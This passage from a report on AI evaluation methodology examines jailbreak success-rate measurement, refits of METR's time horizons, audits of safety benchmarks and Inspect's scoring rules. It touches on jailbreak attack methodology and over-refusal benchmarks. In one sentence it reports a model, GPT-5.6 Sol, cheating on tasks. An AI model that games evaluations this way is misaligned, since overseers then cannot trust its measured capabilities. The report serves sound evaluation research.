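They recommend that researchers meet the condition of coherence by writing down a threat model before testing. The threat model should state what counts as success, what population of goals the test represents, and what the attacker knows and can do, including the number of tries. It should also state whether the attacker may use a different prompt for each goal or must use one prompt for all, and whether the researchers tuned the attack on the same goals they use to score it.

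Tuning an attack and scoring it on the same goals can inflate its success rate through luck alone. Suppose researchers test 20 prompt templates on the same 100 goals, and each template has a 50% chance of success on any goal. If their results are independent, the highest-scoring template will score about 59% on average, although it is no better than the others. Its expected score on new goals is still 50%.

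The goals must fit what the researchers claim to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests about political activities that Chu and colleagues had treated as violations of OpenAI's policy. They judged that answering would clearly break the policy in one case and clearly wouldn't in two, and that the other seven were borderline. Several asked whether the model could do something but didn't ask it to. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

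A higher attack success rate in one category than in another doesn't show that a model is more vulnerable there, because the requests in that category may be easier. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. Comparing the rates would make sense if researchers drew each category's requests from real use, but the rates would then describe how often the model complies in practice, not how vulnerable it is in an absolute sense.

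They also recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each target system and each attack, and correcting the ASR where error rates differ substantially. Using the same judge throughout is not enough to make rates comparable, as the example of 60% and 46% shows. It is also not always necessary, because two judges suited to different languages can produce comparable rates if they apply the same definition of success accurately.

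Researchers usually need detailed records of individual attempts to correct a comparison afterwards. Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments on Huang and colleagues' attack because the logged data were not enough to recalculate the rates.

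## METR's time horizon refitted under other assumptions

METR publishes its analysis code and the results of its individual runs, so anyone can recalculate its time horizons. In 2026, METR staff and several outsiders did so. They mostly kept the recorded passes and failures and changed how the code converts them into a time horizon.

### From passes and fails to a duration

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Models were quickly outgrowing ordinary benchmarks, and researchers had no intuitive scale for comparing very weak models with very strong ones. The time horizon uses human working time as that scale.

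Time Horizon 1.1, the version METR used for much of 2026, has 228 tasks in 79 families, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts as its length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

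Each model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. The curve that METR fits to each model's results is logistic. For a task of length $t$, the chance of success $p$ is given by

$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}} \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

The fitting program looks for the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed results most probable. Under METR's square-root weighting, a family of 16 tasks has four times the influence of a single task. When $t$ equals $h$, the odds are even, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The slope $\beta$ sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, which gives

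$$50\%\text{ horizon} = h \qquad\qquad 80\%\text{ horizon} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

A model with a 50% horizon of 8 hours has an 80% horizon of 2 hours if its slope is 1, and 30 minutes if its slope is 0.5. METR estimated in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.6.

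A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks about as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. On tasks 90 minutes to 3 hours long, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The penalty that flattened the curves

With the slope penalty that METR removed in March 2026, the fitting program maximized something slightly different from the likelihood:

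$$10 \times (\text{weighted log likelihood}) - \beta^2$$

The last term penalizes large slopes. Alexander Barry of METR reports that this penalty raised the 50% horizons of strong models, lowered those of weak models, and had less effect on models in between.

The effects are opposite because the data for strong and weak models lie on different parts of their curves. A strong model's horizon is longer than most of the tasks, so the results mainly fix the part of its curve where success is common. Suppose they fix its success rate at 80% on one-hour tasks. The curve then reaches 50% at 4 hours with a slope of 1, and at about 5 hours 40 minutes with a slope of 0.8. A weak model's horizon is shorter than most of the tasks. If the results fix its success rate at 20% on one-hour tasks, its horizon is 15 minutes with a slope of 1 and less than 11 minutes with a slope of 0.8.

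The penalty therefore slightly exaggerated the growth from weak models to strong ones. Removing it lowered recent models' horizons by at most 20%, or roughly six weeks of progress if horizons double every four months. The penalty also generally lowered 80% horizons, because a shallower curve puts more distance between the 80% and 50% points. METR's code still contains the penalty but now multiplies the likelihood by 100,000 instead of 10, which makes the penalty negligible.

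### Other curves for the same results

Barry also refitted the results with eleven other curves and fitting methods. Some gave all models one slope or capped the predicted success rate at 99.5%. Others dropped the logistic shape, and the simplest of these was a rolling average. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Barry didn't spend long on each method and warns that some may contain mistakes.

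The logistic curve gives long 50% horizons partly because models sometimes fail very easy tasks. Barry demonstrated this by altering Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon rose from about 1 hour 10 minutes to over 2 hours.

By the formulas above, the slope rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9. The original curve predicts failure on about 2% of one-minute tasks, and the steeper curve on about 0.3%. A few real failures on such tasks are very improbable under the steeper curve, so the fitting program returns a shallower one. To also match the results on tasks of a few hours, the shallower curve has to cross 50% at a longer task length.

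It's awkward for a capability metric to fall when a model does better. But the effect on the 50% horizon was substantial only for Opus 4.6, the model closest to the limit of the task suite. No task was longer than 30 hours, so there was little data on where its success rate drops below half.

Giving every model the same slope reduces this problem, and this version predicted best in Barry's tests. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, confirmed that it usually predicts better than METR's standard method, then improved on it. Under the logistic curve, each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They instead estimated this relationship from the data and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

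Their estimates scored better on average than the shared-slope curve on all 12 of their measures of predictive accuracy, though for most individual models the improvement could be noise. The estimates changed most for six models, mostly from the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of these models' new horizons fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the new curves were nearly the same as the old ones.

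The paper's statistical model also gives each AI an overall ability score based on all the tasks. When rescaled, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$), and more closely than the paper's own improved horizons do. METR's figure may therefore be a good measure of general ability on these tasks even where it is a poor estimate of the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time.

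### Different tasks and different task lengths

Of the 228 tasks, 34 are public, meaning their instructions and solutions are online. Barry recalculated the horizons without them because models might have seen them in training. Most 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%.

Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five public machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 passed 0% to 50% of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 passed 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at this kind of optimization problem elsewhere, so Barry thinks the scores are probably legitimate. A handful of tasks can therefore change a model's horizon by almost five hours. In early 2026, Opus 4.5's horizon was about 5 hours. If it was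 among those that changed by 10% or less, removing the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from about 2.4 times Opus 4.5's to about 1.4 times.

Task lengths are also uncertain. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. With errors that large, the tasks listed as longest are probably shorter on average than their listed lengths, because overestimated tasks are more likely to end up at the top of the list.

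One of Barry's two corrections treats every task longer than 8 hours as taking 8 hours, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. Some horizons stayed above 8 hours, so Barry infers that gross overestimates of a few long tasks don't explain the high figures. However, with tasks capped at 8 hours, any horizon above that is an extrapolation beyond the longest task.

The other correction adds more noise to the task lengths, measures how much the horizons grow, and extrapolates back to zero noise. The table shows Opus 4.6's 50% horizon in hours, as of March 2026. Most of the unadjusted figures are calculated from Barry's adjusted figures and percentage changes.

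| Curve | All tasks | All tasks, noise-adjusted | Private tasks | Private tasks, noise-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| Logistic, success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Weibull (a curve from survival analysis) | 11.2 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 5.2 |

After the adjustment, the choice of curve matters much less, but the adjustment itself is very uncertain. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contain, the horizon rose by anywhere from 0% to 150%. Barry can't rule out a true correction of zero, or one as large as 60%.

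### How much the confidence intervals cover

Barry concludes that reasonable analysis choices generally keep a horizon inside METR's confidence interval, and that the choice of tasks matters more than the analysis. The intervals are wide. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally.

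Barry's conclusion holds for each change to Opus 4.6's estimate on its own, but only barely for all of them together. With private tasks only and the noise adjustment, all four estimates are close to the bottom of the published interval, and two are slightly below it. Most of the changes also lower the estimate, so someone who accepts several of them should expect Opus 4.6's horizon to be in the lower part of the published interval.

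METR calculates the intervals by repeatedly resampling task families, then tasks within them, then attempts. This shows how much the result depends on which tasks of this kind are in the suite, but it can't account for other kinds of work. Thomas Kwa, one of the metric's main authors, wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks.

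*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) suggests a similar gap within AI research itself. At 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure for its internal work and 41 times longer than Google's. The extrapolation relied on a separate index of general capability, so some of the gap may come from the extrapolation itself rather than the tasks. But even a small part of the gap would exceed the effect of any curve Barry tried.

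The rule for what counts as success can affect the time horizon as much as the choice of tasks does. Counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as success changes its time horizon far more than fitting a different curve does.

### A horizon measured against human reliability

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an early 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a fixed 50% success rate is the wrong standard for judging when AI reaches human level, because people also fail long tasks. METR's curve for its human testers implies a success rate of 22% on 16-hour tasks and, if extended, about 3% on month-long tasks.

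The post defines a model's horizon as the task length at which its curve meets the human one. If $h_m$ and $\beta_m$ describe the model and $h_p$ and $\beta_p$ the people, the curves meet at a length $t^*$ given by

$$\log t^* = \frac{\beta_m \log h_m - \beta_p \log h_p}{\beta_m - \beta_p}$$

GPT-5's 50% horizon was 137 minutes and the human testers' was 98 minutes. The testers' success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer, so GPT-5 was more reliable only on tasks shorter than about 4.5 hours, where the two curves met. When the horizon is defined as the task length at which the curves meet, it doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

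The human-relative horizon is very sensitive to the model's slope when that slope is close to the human slope, because the denominator approaches zero. The slope per doubling of task length was 0.38 for the human testers, 0.58 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) and 0.40 for Claude Opus 4.5 (December 2025). The human-relative horizon was 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years, for Opus 4.5. If Opus 4.5 had the same 50% horizon but a slope of 0.42, its human-relative horizon would have been about 16 years.

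The post warns against taking the 444 billion figure seriously and repeats the calculation with a hypothetical group of better testers, who succeed on 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%. Opus 4.5's horizon then falls to 35.9 minutes, slightly below the 39.4 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The choice of human baseline therefore changes which model ranks higher, as well as the horizon estimates.

The post argues that its forecast is steadier than the individual scores. It projected that models would overtake the measured human baseline at every task length in September 2026, and baselines of 50% and 80% on 16-hour tasks moved that date only to December 2026 and April 2027, respectively. But these dates depend on extending the human curve far beyond the tasks anyone attempted. METR also considers its testers' failure rates a weak baseline because they had poor incentives to finish long tasks,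 so a model that beats them on a 16-hour task may have beaten people who gave up.

The post's idea is still reasonable. Someone choosing between a person and a model for a job needs to compare their reliability, and METR's 50% horizon doesn't compare them. A useful comparison would need testers paid enough to keep going.

### Growth rates and the 2026 updates

Kwa regards the growth rate as more important than any single model's horizon, and it has held up better. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles, but the time between doublings stays the same, because

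$$\log(2h) = \log 2 + \log h$$

and adding a constant to every point doesn't change the slope of a line.

Several disputed conventions have roughly this effect. If two testers finish a task in 1 hour and 4 hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours and the arithmetic mean is 2.5. Kwa estimates that using the arithmetic mean throughout would increase task lengths by about 25%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

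As Nguyen and Fithian point out, METR's logistic curves use no information about when a model came out, so nothing in the fit forces horizons to grow at a steady rate over time. This undercuts *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 critique, which argues that the steady trend comes almost automatically from the logistic curve because a new model that solves one more long task will land close to the line. The critique's stronger point is that METR mostly adds models it expects to advance the frontier.

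Forecasts of the time horizon are less certain than its past trend. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (February 2026), Jonas Moss fitted four statistical models that matched METR's data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. METR also moved its evaluations to Inspect, an open-source testing program. One commentary on the release, *METR Time Horizons*, puts growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. These rates correspond to doubling times of about 3.6 and 7.6 months.

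METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the new suite of longer tasks as already nearly saturated, meaning that the best models passed most of it. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest estimates on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using a further expanded set of tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that exponential growth continued. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

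A time horizon of a working week is more than three times Opus 4.6's 12 hours in March, but the two figures come from different sets of tasks, so the change of tasks may explain some of the increase. The update also included work that needs judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful.

### What METR and outsiders could each check

METR could call the slope penalty a mistake because it knew what its program was supposed to compute. An outsider reading the code would have seen an ordinary statistical technique with an unusual setting. METR could also ask Anthropic about its training data, and it knew why people had failed tasks. Kwa explains that METR excluded failed attempts when calculating task lengths because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. ErnestScribbler's increase of 28% to 47% may be too large if many of those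 failures had little to do with how long the task takes.

But METR's staff also decided which alternatives were worth trying. Barry fitted a flexible curve to each model separately, and these curves predicted held-out tasks less well than the shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian used only METR's public data but assumed something different about what the models have in common. They fitted one flexible curve to all the models together, which revealed the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

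Outsiders can use only the data that METR releases. ErnestScribbler suspects that stronger testers may have attempted the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and could change the doubling time. Testing this requires data that METR had not released when ErnestScribbler asked for it.

All these refits use the same human times, so their agreement about the doubling time can't confirm that those times are right. METR only estimated the lengths of most of the longer tasks. Kwa passes on a colleague's warning that if those estimates are consistently off, METR could also be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

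## Audits of published scores and benchmarks

Most of the cases so far were found when someone closely examined a single metric. They show that definitions can change results, but not how common this is in published safety research. Two kinds of audit provide some evidence of how common it is. Some researchers read many papers and record how each one defines and reports its metrics. Others recompute the scores on a few benchmarks.

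### Shared labels in a catalogue of safety benchmarks

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026. Its entry for each metric gives the formula and any departure from standard usage. Solanke identifies six main families of labels that benchmarks share but define differently. The table gives one mismatch from each family.

| Label | Meaning in one benchmark | Meaning in another |
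|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct answers to short factual questions (SimpleQA) | Obedience to explicit rules (RuLES) |
| F1 | Sorting content into moderation classes (GuardEval) | Spotting claims that a source document doesn't support (MiniCheck) |
| Safety score | Keeping forbidden information secret (NESSiE) | A weighted score for medical safety (MedSafetyBench) |
| Refusal rate | Refusals of harmful requests (SafetyPrompts) | Refusals of harmless requests (OR-Bench) |
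| Attack success | Every successful jailbreak | Successful jailbreaks after merging those with the same strategy |
| Composite score | Equal weights for all parts (CASTLE) | A weighted average that also depends on a check for cheating (PostTrainBench) |

The mismatches in refusal rate and attack success are more troubling than the one in accuracy. A model that refuses everything would score 100% on both refusal rates, which is the best possible result on SafetyPrompts and the worst on OR-Bench. If ten successful jailbreaks use only two strategies, the count of successful attacks is ten under one definition and two under the other. SimpleQA and RuLES both calculate accuracy by dividing correct outputs by the total, and few readers would mistake knowing facts for following rules. Solanke rates the danger of comparing accuracies by name as high, which seems too severe.

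The catalogue also documents the opposite problem, in which several names describe nearly the same measurement. NESSiE tests models on pairs of cases, one where the model should withhold information and one where it should provide it. The benchmark reports a safe score, a helpful score and a joint score for getting both right. All three come from one keyword search, so they are not independent evidence. The joint score does add some information, because a model that is safe on 80% of pairs and helpful on 80% could get both right on anywhere from 60% to 80% of them.

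Solanke does not count how often labels conflict, and concedes that a full count would strengthen the argument. The catalogue therefore shows that conflicting definitions exist in each family, but not what share of safety benchmarks they affect.

### Reviews that count

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on the share of outputs that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those include a justification for them. The benchmarks typically report a single figure with no confidence interval.

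Yu and colleagues also propose a change of normalization. A refusal rate treats every kind of harmful request as equally common, so they multiply the share of requests that a model doesn't refuse by how often people make such requests:

$$\text{estimated exposure} = (1-\text{refusal rate})\times\text{prevalence}$$

Claude 3 Haiku refused 80.6% of requests involving violence or extremism and 84.8% of those for sexual content, so its refusal rates make it look slightly worse on violence. But in a collection of real conversations, requests for sexual content were about 7.5 times as common (5.93% against 0.79%). The exposure formula multiplies each category's frequency by the share of its requests that the model didn't refuse. It gives about 0.9% of all queries for sexual content and 0.15% for violence, which reverses the order. The paper's table lists 0.12% for sexual content and 1.15% for violence.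 Those figures don't follow from the formula, and someone may have swapped the two entries.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 8.1% of these concern alignment, so the results describe the wider field. Exact matching, which counts an answer as correct only if it equals the expected one, was a metric in 81.3% of the benchmarks and the only metric in 40.7%. The rules for extracting an answer from a model's text therefore matter across most of the field. Language models served as judges at least some of the time in 17.1% of the benchmarks.

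Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For the rest, if two models swap ranks under a new definition, readers can't easily tell whether the original lead was more than noise. About 80% of benchmarks gave separate scores for parts of the test, so readers can often calculate a macro average when the paper gives only a pooled one. Bean and colleagues also recorded how each benchmark combined its results, but did not report how many used each method.

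The review's percentages are approximate. Two reviewers read the same paper in only 46 cases, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The review also omits benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at a conference. This omission matters for safety because companies run many of the tests that people quote.

Heumüller and Ortmeier (2025), in *Previously on... Automating Code Review*, give an example of what a fuller count might include in a smaller field. They examined 24 papers on programs that review computer code and found 48 combinations of a task and a metric, 22 of which appeared in only one paper. One paper reported an "area under the curve" without specifying which of two common curves it used, and came with no code that readers could check. Like the audit of translation papers, this one doesn't measure how many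 conclusions are false.

Agent benchmarks may be less well documented than older benchmarks. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their evaluations. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older question-and-answer benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight agent papers fully specified the software environment. Twelve papers are too few to support conclusions about the whole field, but a gap is to be expected because agent tests have more parts to describe.

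### A leaderboard that charged robots for succeeding

Readers can't learn from a paper what a scoring program does when it runs. In *Rewarding Success as Risk*, Jiang (2026) examined the scoring program for VLA-Arena, a public leaderboard for models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The leaderboard lists each model's success rate and average safety cost. Events such as hitting an obstacle or knocking something over add 10 points to the cost, so readers take a lower cost to mean a safer robot.

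The old program decided whether an object had fallen by comparing its final position with a stored starting position, but the stored position was often wrong. For some objects, it was about 7 centimeters too high, so they seemed to drop as soon as the scene settled. For teapots, the program stored a random orientation and then loaded a scene in which the teapot faced another way. When Jiang tested the old program with a robot that never moved, the program reported a fall in 1,352 of 1,560 checks on teapots and in all 1,950 checks on the objects whose stored positions were too high.

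The safety score counted falls only when the robot completed its task, so robots were often penalized for these imaginary falls when they succeeded but never when they failed. The wrong starting positions are clearly a bug. Ignoring falls during failed attempts is closer to a choice of definition, though an odd one for a safety score.

In July 2026 the developers revised the program and labelled the change a non-breaking bug fix. The new version counts an object as fallen only if it tilts by more than 30 degrees, and it checks for falls after failures too. It also registers far more contact between the robot's gripper and obstacles. It reported no falls in 5,720 checks with the motionless robot.

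Jiang scored the same 1,100 attempts by two models, $\pi_0$ and SmolVLA, with both versions:

| | $\pi_0$ | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 89.4% | 36.0% |
| Old program: cost per success | 7.08 | 10.23 |
| Old program: cost per failure | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| **Old program: average cost** | **6.36** | **3.92** |
| New program: cost per success | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| New program: cost per failure | 6.96 | 23.71 |
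| **New program: average cost** | **1.08** | **15.30** |

For exactly the same robot behavior, SmolVLA looks safer under the old program and $\pi_0$ looks much safer under the new one. The old figures also show Simpson's paradox. $\pi_0$ has a lower average cost than SmolVLA on both successes and failures, but a higher average overall, because successful attempts have higher costs and $\pi_0$ succeeds far more often.

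Without the cost added for falls, the two models' costs under the old program differ by only 0.15 points, which could be chance. Under the new program, nearly the whole gap comes from failed attempts. SmolVLA fails more often, and its failures involve more contact with obstacles. Jiang considers neither program's ordering of the models a validated safety ranking, because the old cost rises with success and the new one rises with failure.

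The effect on the published leaderboard is harder to establish because the leaderboard has no records of individual attempts. Jiang found a way to identify the program version from the published averages. On one set of tasks, a separate flaw in the old program makes the cost exactly ten times the number of successes per attempt. Of the 30 entries, 26 fit this pattern, so they probably came from the old program, although another version could have produced the same figures by coincidence.

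Jiang then estimated how removing the false charges would change the ranking. On the tasks in the table, 6 of the 435 pairs among the 30 entries would swap under every assumption consistent with the published figures, and 93 would swap under the most likely set of values. On a harder level of the same tasks, the counts are 1 and 12. At least a few published comparisons are therefore probably wrong, and on the tasks in the table about a fifth could be.

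The program has been corrected, but the version that users install with Python's standard package tool still has the old check, as do 14 of the 18 public copies of the code. Jiang recommends that leaderboards publish the versions of the scoring program and simulator, the starting conditions and the random seeds behind each entry. They should also release a log of every check in every attempt, so that others can rescore old results without running the robots again. Developers should report costs separately for successes and failures, and should run a motionless robot through the checks whenever they change the program. This test is especially easy to run because it needs no AI model, and it would have caught this fault before anyone published a score.

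### A wrong score and a stable ranking

Another audit found that correcting a score can leave the ranking almost unchanged. In *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) studied benchmarks from software engineering, not AI safety. These benchmarks test methods for diagnosing failures in online services made of many small programs. Each method uses monitoring data to rank the likely causes of a failure, and its score is the share of cases in which it ranks the true cause first.

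The paper behind one of these benchmarks, RCAEval, gives a method called TraceRCA a score of 0.66 on a train-ticketing application. When Hu and colleagues ran the released code on the 90 cases, it crashed on 17 of them. They could reproduce the published figure only by dropping those cases:

$$\frac{48}{73} = 0.66 \qquad\qquad \frac{48}{90} = 0.533$$

The RCAEval paper defines the score as a share of all cases, so 0.533 is the figure that matches its own definition.

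Hu and colleagues found that scoring only valid outputs changed the ranking in 1 of 71 comparisons between published methods on this release of RCAEval, and in none of 82 on the other data they tested. In the one that changed, a method called CIRCA leads TraceRCA by a single case when all 90 cases are counted, but trails it by 11 points when failures are dropped.

This is good evidence that a published score can be quite inaccurate while most rankings hold, but 1 change in 71 comparisons overstates how stable the rankings are. Only four methods had any failures that could be dropped, all on the train-ticketing application. In 49 of the comparisons, neither method had any, so the ranking could not change. Of the other 22, 1 changed. Most of the rest held because the methods were far apart, with a gap over all cases of more than 10 points in 19 of the 22.

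The choice of input data had a much larger effect. For two of its applications, RCAEval supplies a full table of monitoring data and a reduced one. The released program reads the full table, while the documentation describes the reduced one. Switching between them changed 5 of 12 comparisons. On a simulated shop, CIRCA beats a method called RCD by 31.5 points with the reduced table and loses to it by 9.6 points with the full one, and neither gap is likely to be due to chance. Readers could not detect this effect from the formula for the score alone.

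The audit also tested whether a method that leads on average leads on every application. Of 23 average leads of one published method over another, 7 reversed on at least one application. Hu and colleagues found that a lead usually held on every application if its average size exceeded its standard deviation across applications. Of the 15 leads that met this condition, 14 held on every application, compared with 2 of the other 8.

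Much of that pattern is arithmetic. With $k$ applications, one value can't be more than $(k-1)/\sqrt{k}$ standard deviations from the average, so a lead must hold everywhere if

$$\text{margin} > \frac{k-1}{\sqrt{k}} \times \text{spread}$$

These benchmarks have three or four applications, which give multipliers of 1.15 and 1.5. A margin larger than the spread therefore nearly guarantees the result. The spread is still worth publishing because leaderboards usually give only the margin.

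### When failures are common and uneven

Rankings were less stable in cybersecurity. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks. On one task with 1,000 questions, the scoring program could read only two of Gemma-4's answers, both of them correct. The benchmark excludes unreadable answers, so Gemma-4 scored 100%. Its score over all the questions was 0.2%. When the researchers changed the prompts and the method of reading answers, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%, so neither earlier score was a useful estimate of what the model knew.

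On another task, unreadable answers affected nine of the ten models. Keeping those answers and giving them the worst possible mark lowered the nine models' scores by a median of 55.9 points.

Berriche and colleagues then reran all eight benchmarks with standardized prompts, settings and scoring. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. On one 100-question benchmark, the correlation between the old and new rankings was −0.47, so models that had ranked high tended to rank low in the rerun.

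Not all of these shifts can be attributed to metric definitions, because the models wrote new answers and several settings changed at once. Some of the original settings also kept certain models from working properly. One benchmark stopped a model's output at the first line break, which cut off Qwen3.6 during its preliminary reasoning, before it had answered. Letting it finish raised its score by 85.9 points.

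The results are nevertheless compatible with those on fault diagnosis. Dropping failed cases barely changes a ranking when few methods fail and their scores are far apart, but it can badly distort the ranking when one model fails on 998 of 1,000 questions and the other models mostly don't fail.

### What catalogues and recomputations can establish

Cataloguing the metrics that benchmarks use shows how common a practice is, but not how much it affects results. Yu and colleagues report that 79% of safety benchmarks rely on pass-or-fail rates, but a finer measure might rank the same models in the same order. Recomputing a published score with a different metric shows exactly how much the choice mattered in that case. It is little evidence about other cases, especially since auditors tend to look where they expect trouble.

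The auditors are fairly open about how they selected their examples. Berriche and colleagues chose cybersecurity partly because failures there are "unusually observable", since researchers can check many answers against official databases. Jiang's reversal between $\pi_0$ and SmolVLA was the strongest found in a wider search. After Jiang excluded a faulty model from that search, 3 of 24 comparisons reversed significantly and 2 met the study's criteria for a reversal. Those 24 comparisons are a better guide to how often reversals occur than the strongest case alone, though they all come from a single leaderboard. Jiang repeated the $\pi_0$ and SmolVLA comparison with new random seeds and a plan fixed in advance, so that reversal is unlikely to be due to chance.

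Benchmarks that outsiders can't rerun may look more reliable than they are, because audits can miss their faults. Hu and colleagues found two faults that made a method return its input columns in their original order as its diagnosis. Both were in RCAEval, the only one of the three benchmarks whose released program they could run as supplied. They also looked for the saved outputs behind 23 papers on fault diagnosis. Of the 21 whose releases they could reach, none included the results of every method on every case in its main comparison.

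Audits can have faults of their own. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) lists seven faults in code for checking benchmarks, including one its authors introduced while fixing another. According to the paper, readers can't tell from the reported numbers whether an audit found no problem or looked in the wrong place. Hu and colleagues themselves began by reading the full data table, and noticed the problem only because one method's score didn't match its published figure.

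None of these audits recomputed a random sample of published safety results, so there is still no good estimate of how often a different definition would change a conclusion.

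## Reporting standards and reference implementations in safety research

Jiang advises leaderboards to publish program versions and a log of every check. This is one of several remedies for inconsistent metrics. Shared code can keep two teams from unknowingly computing the same metric differently. Disclosure rules require teams to tell readers which choices they made. Machine-readable records let a program compare thousands of results, and stored outputs let researchers rescore old answers under a new definition.

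### What Inspect standardizes

In January 2026, METR moved its evaluations to Inspect, a testing program that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) develops with Meridian Labs. An evaluation in Inspect combines a dataset, a procedure for getting answers from a model, and a scorer that judges each answer. Its documentation, UK AISI's *Inspect*, lists more than 200 ready-made evaluations.

Inspect's most important rule for reported rates determines which failed cases count in the denominator. Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, this depends on the source of the failure. If the tested model gives a wrong answer, no answer or an answer in the wrong format, the case stays in the denominator and normally scores zero. If a second model, used as the grader, returns an unreadable verdict, the case is excluded. If the software crashes, the whole run stops by default, but the user can let it continue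 without the crashed case.

Under this rule, Gemma-4, which gave two readable answers out of 1,000, would have scored 0.2% instead of 100%, and readers could at least have seen that something went wrong.

Inspect users can still change the denominator for accuracy. In UK AISI's worked example, four cases produce one correct answer, one wrong answer, one crash and one unreadable verdict. Only the first two count, so accuracy is 1/2. But if the crash happened while the model was working, a user can tell Inspect to score the unfinished work. If the scorer marks it wrong, accuracy falls to 1/3.

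Inspect also records how many cases it scored, but this count can include cases where some attempts got no usable verdict. For example, if a model attempts a case twice and one attempt is correct while the other gets no usable verdict, Inspect by default scores the case 1.0 and doesn't list it as unscored.

### What Inspect leaves to the author

Each evaluation's author chooses the success rule, the judge and the metrics. For example, UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer* describes a text-matching scorer that checks for the right answer at the end of the output, unless the author sets it to check elsewhere or require an exact match. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* explains that Inspect takes a pooled average over groups of questions unless the author selects a macro average.

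Authors also choose how to combine repeated tries. Suppose a model succeeds on two of five tries at a task. Inspect's built-in options include these:

| Way of combining the tries | Score |
|---|---|
| Most common result | 0 |
| Chance that two tries both succeed | 0.1 |
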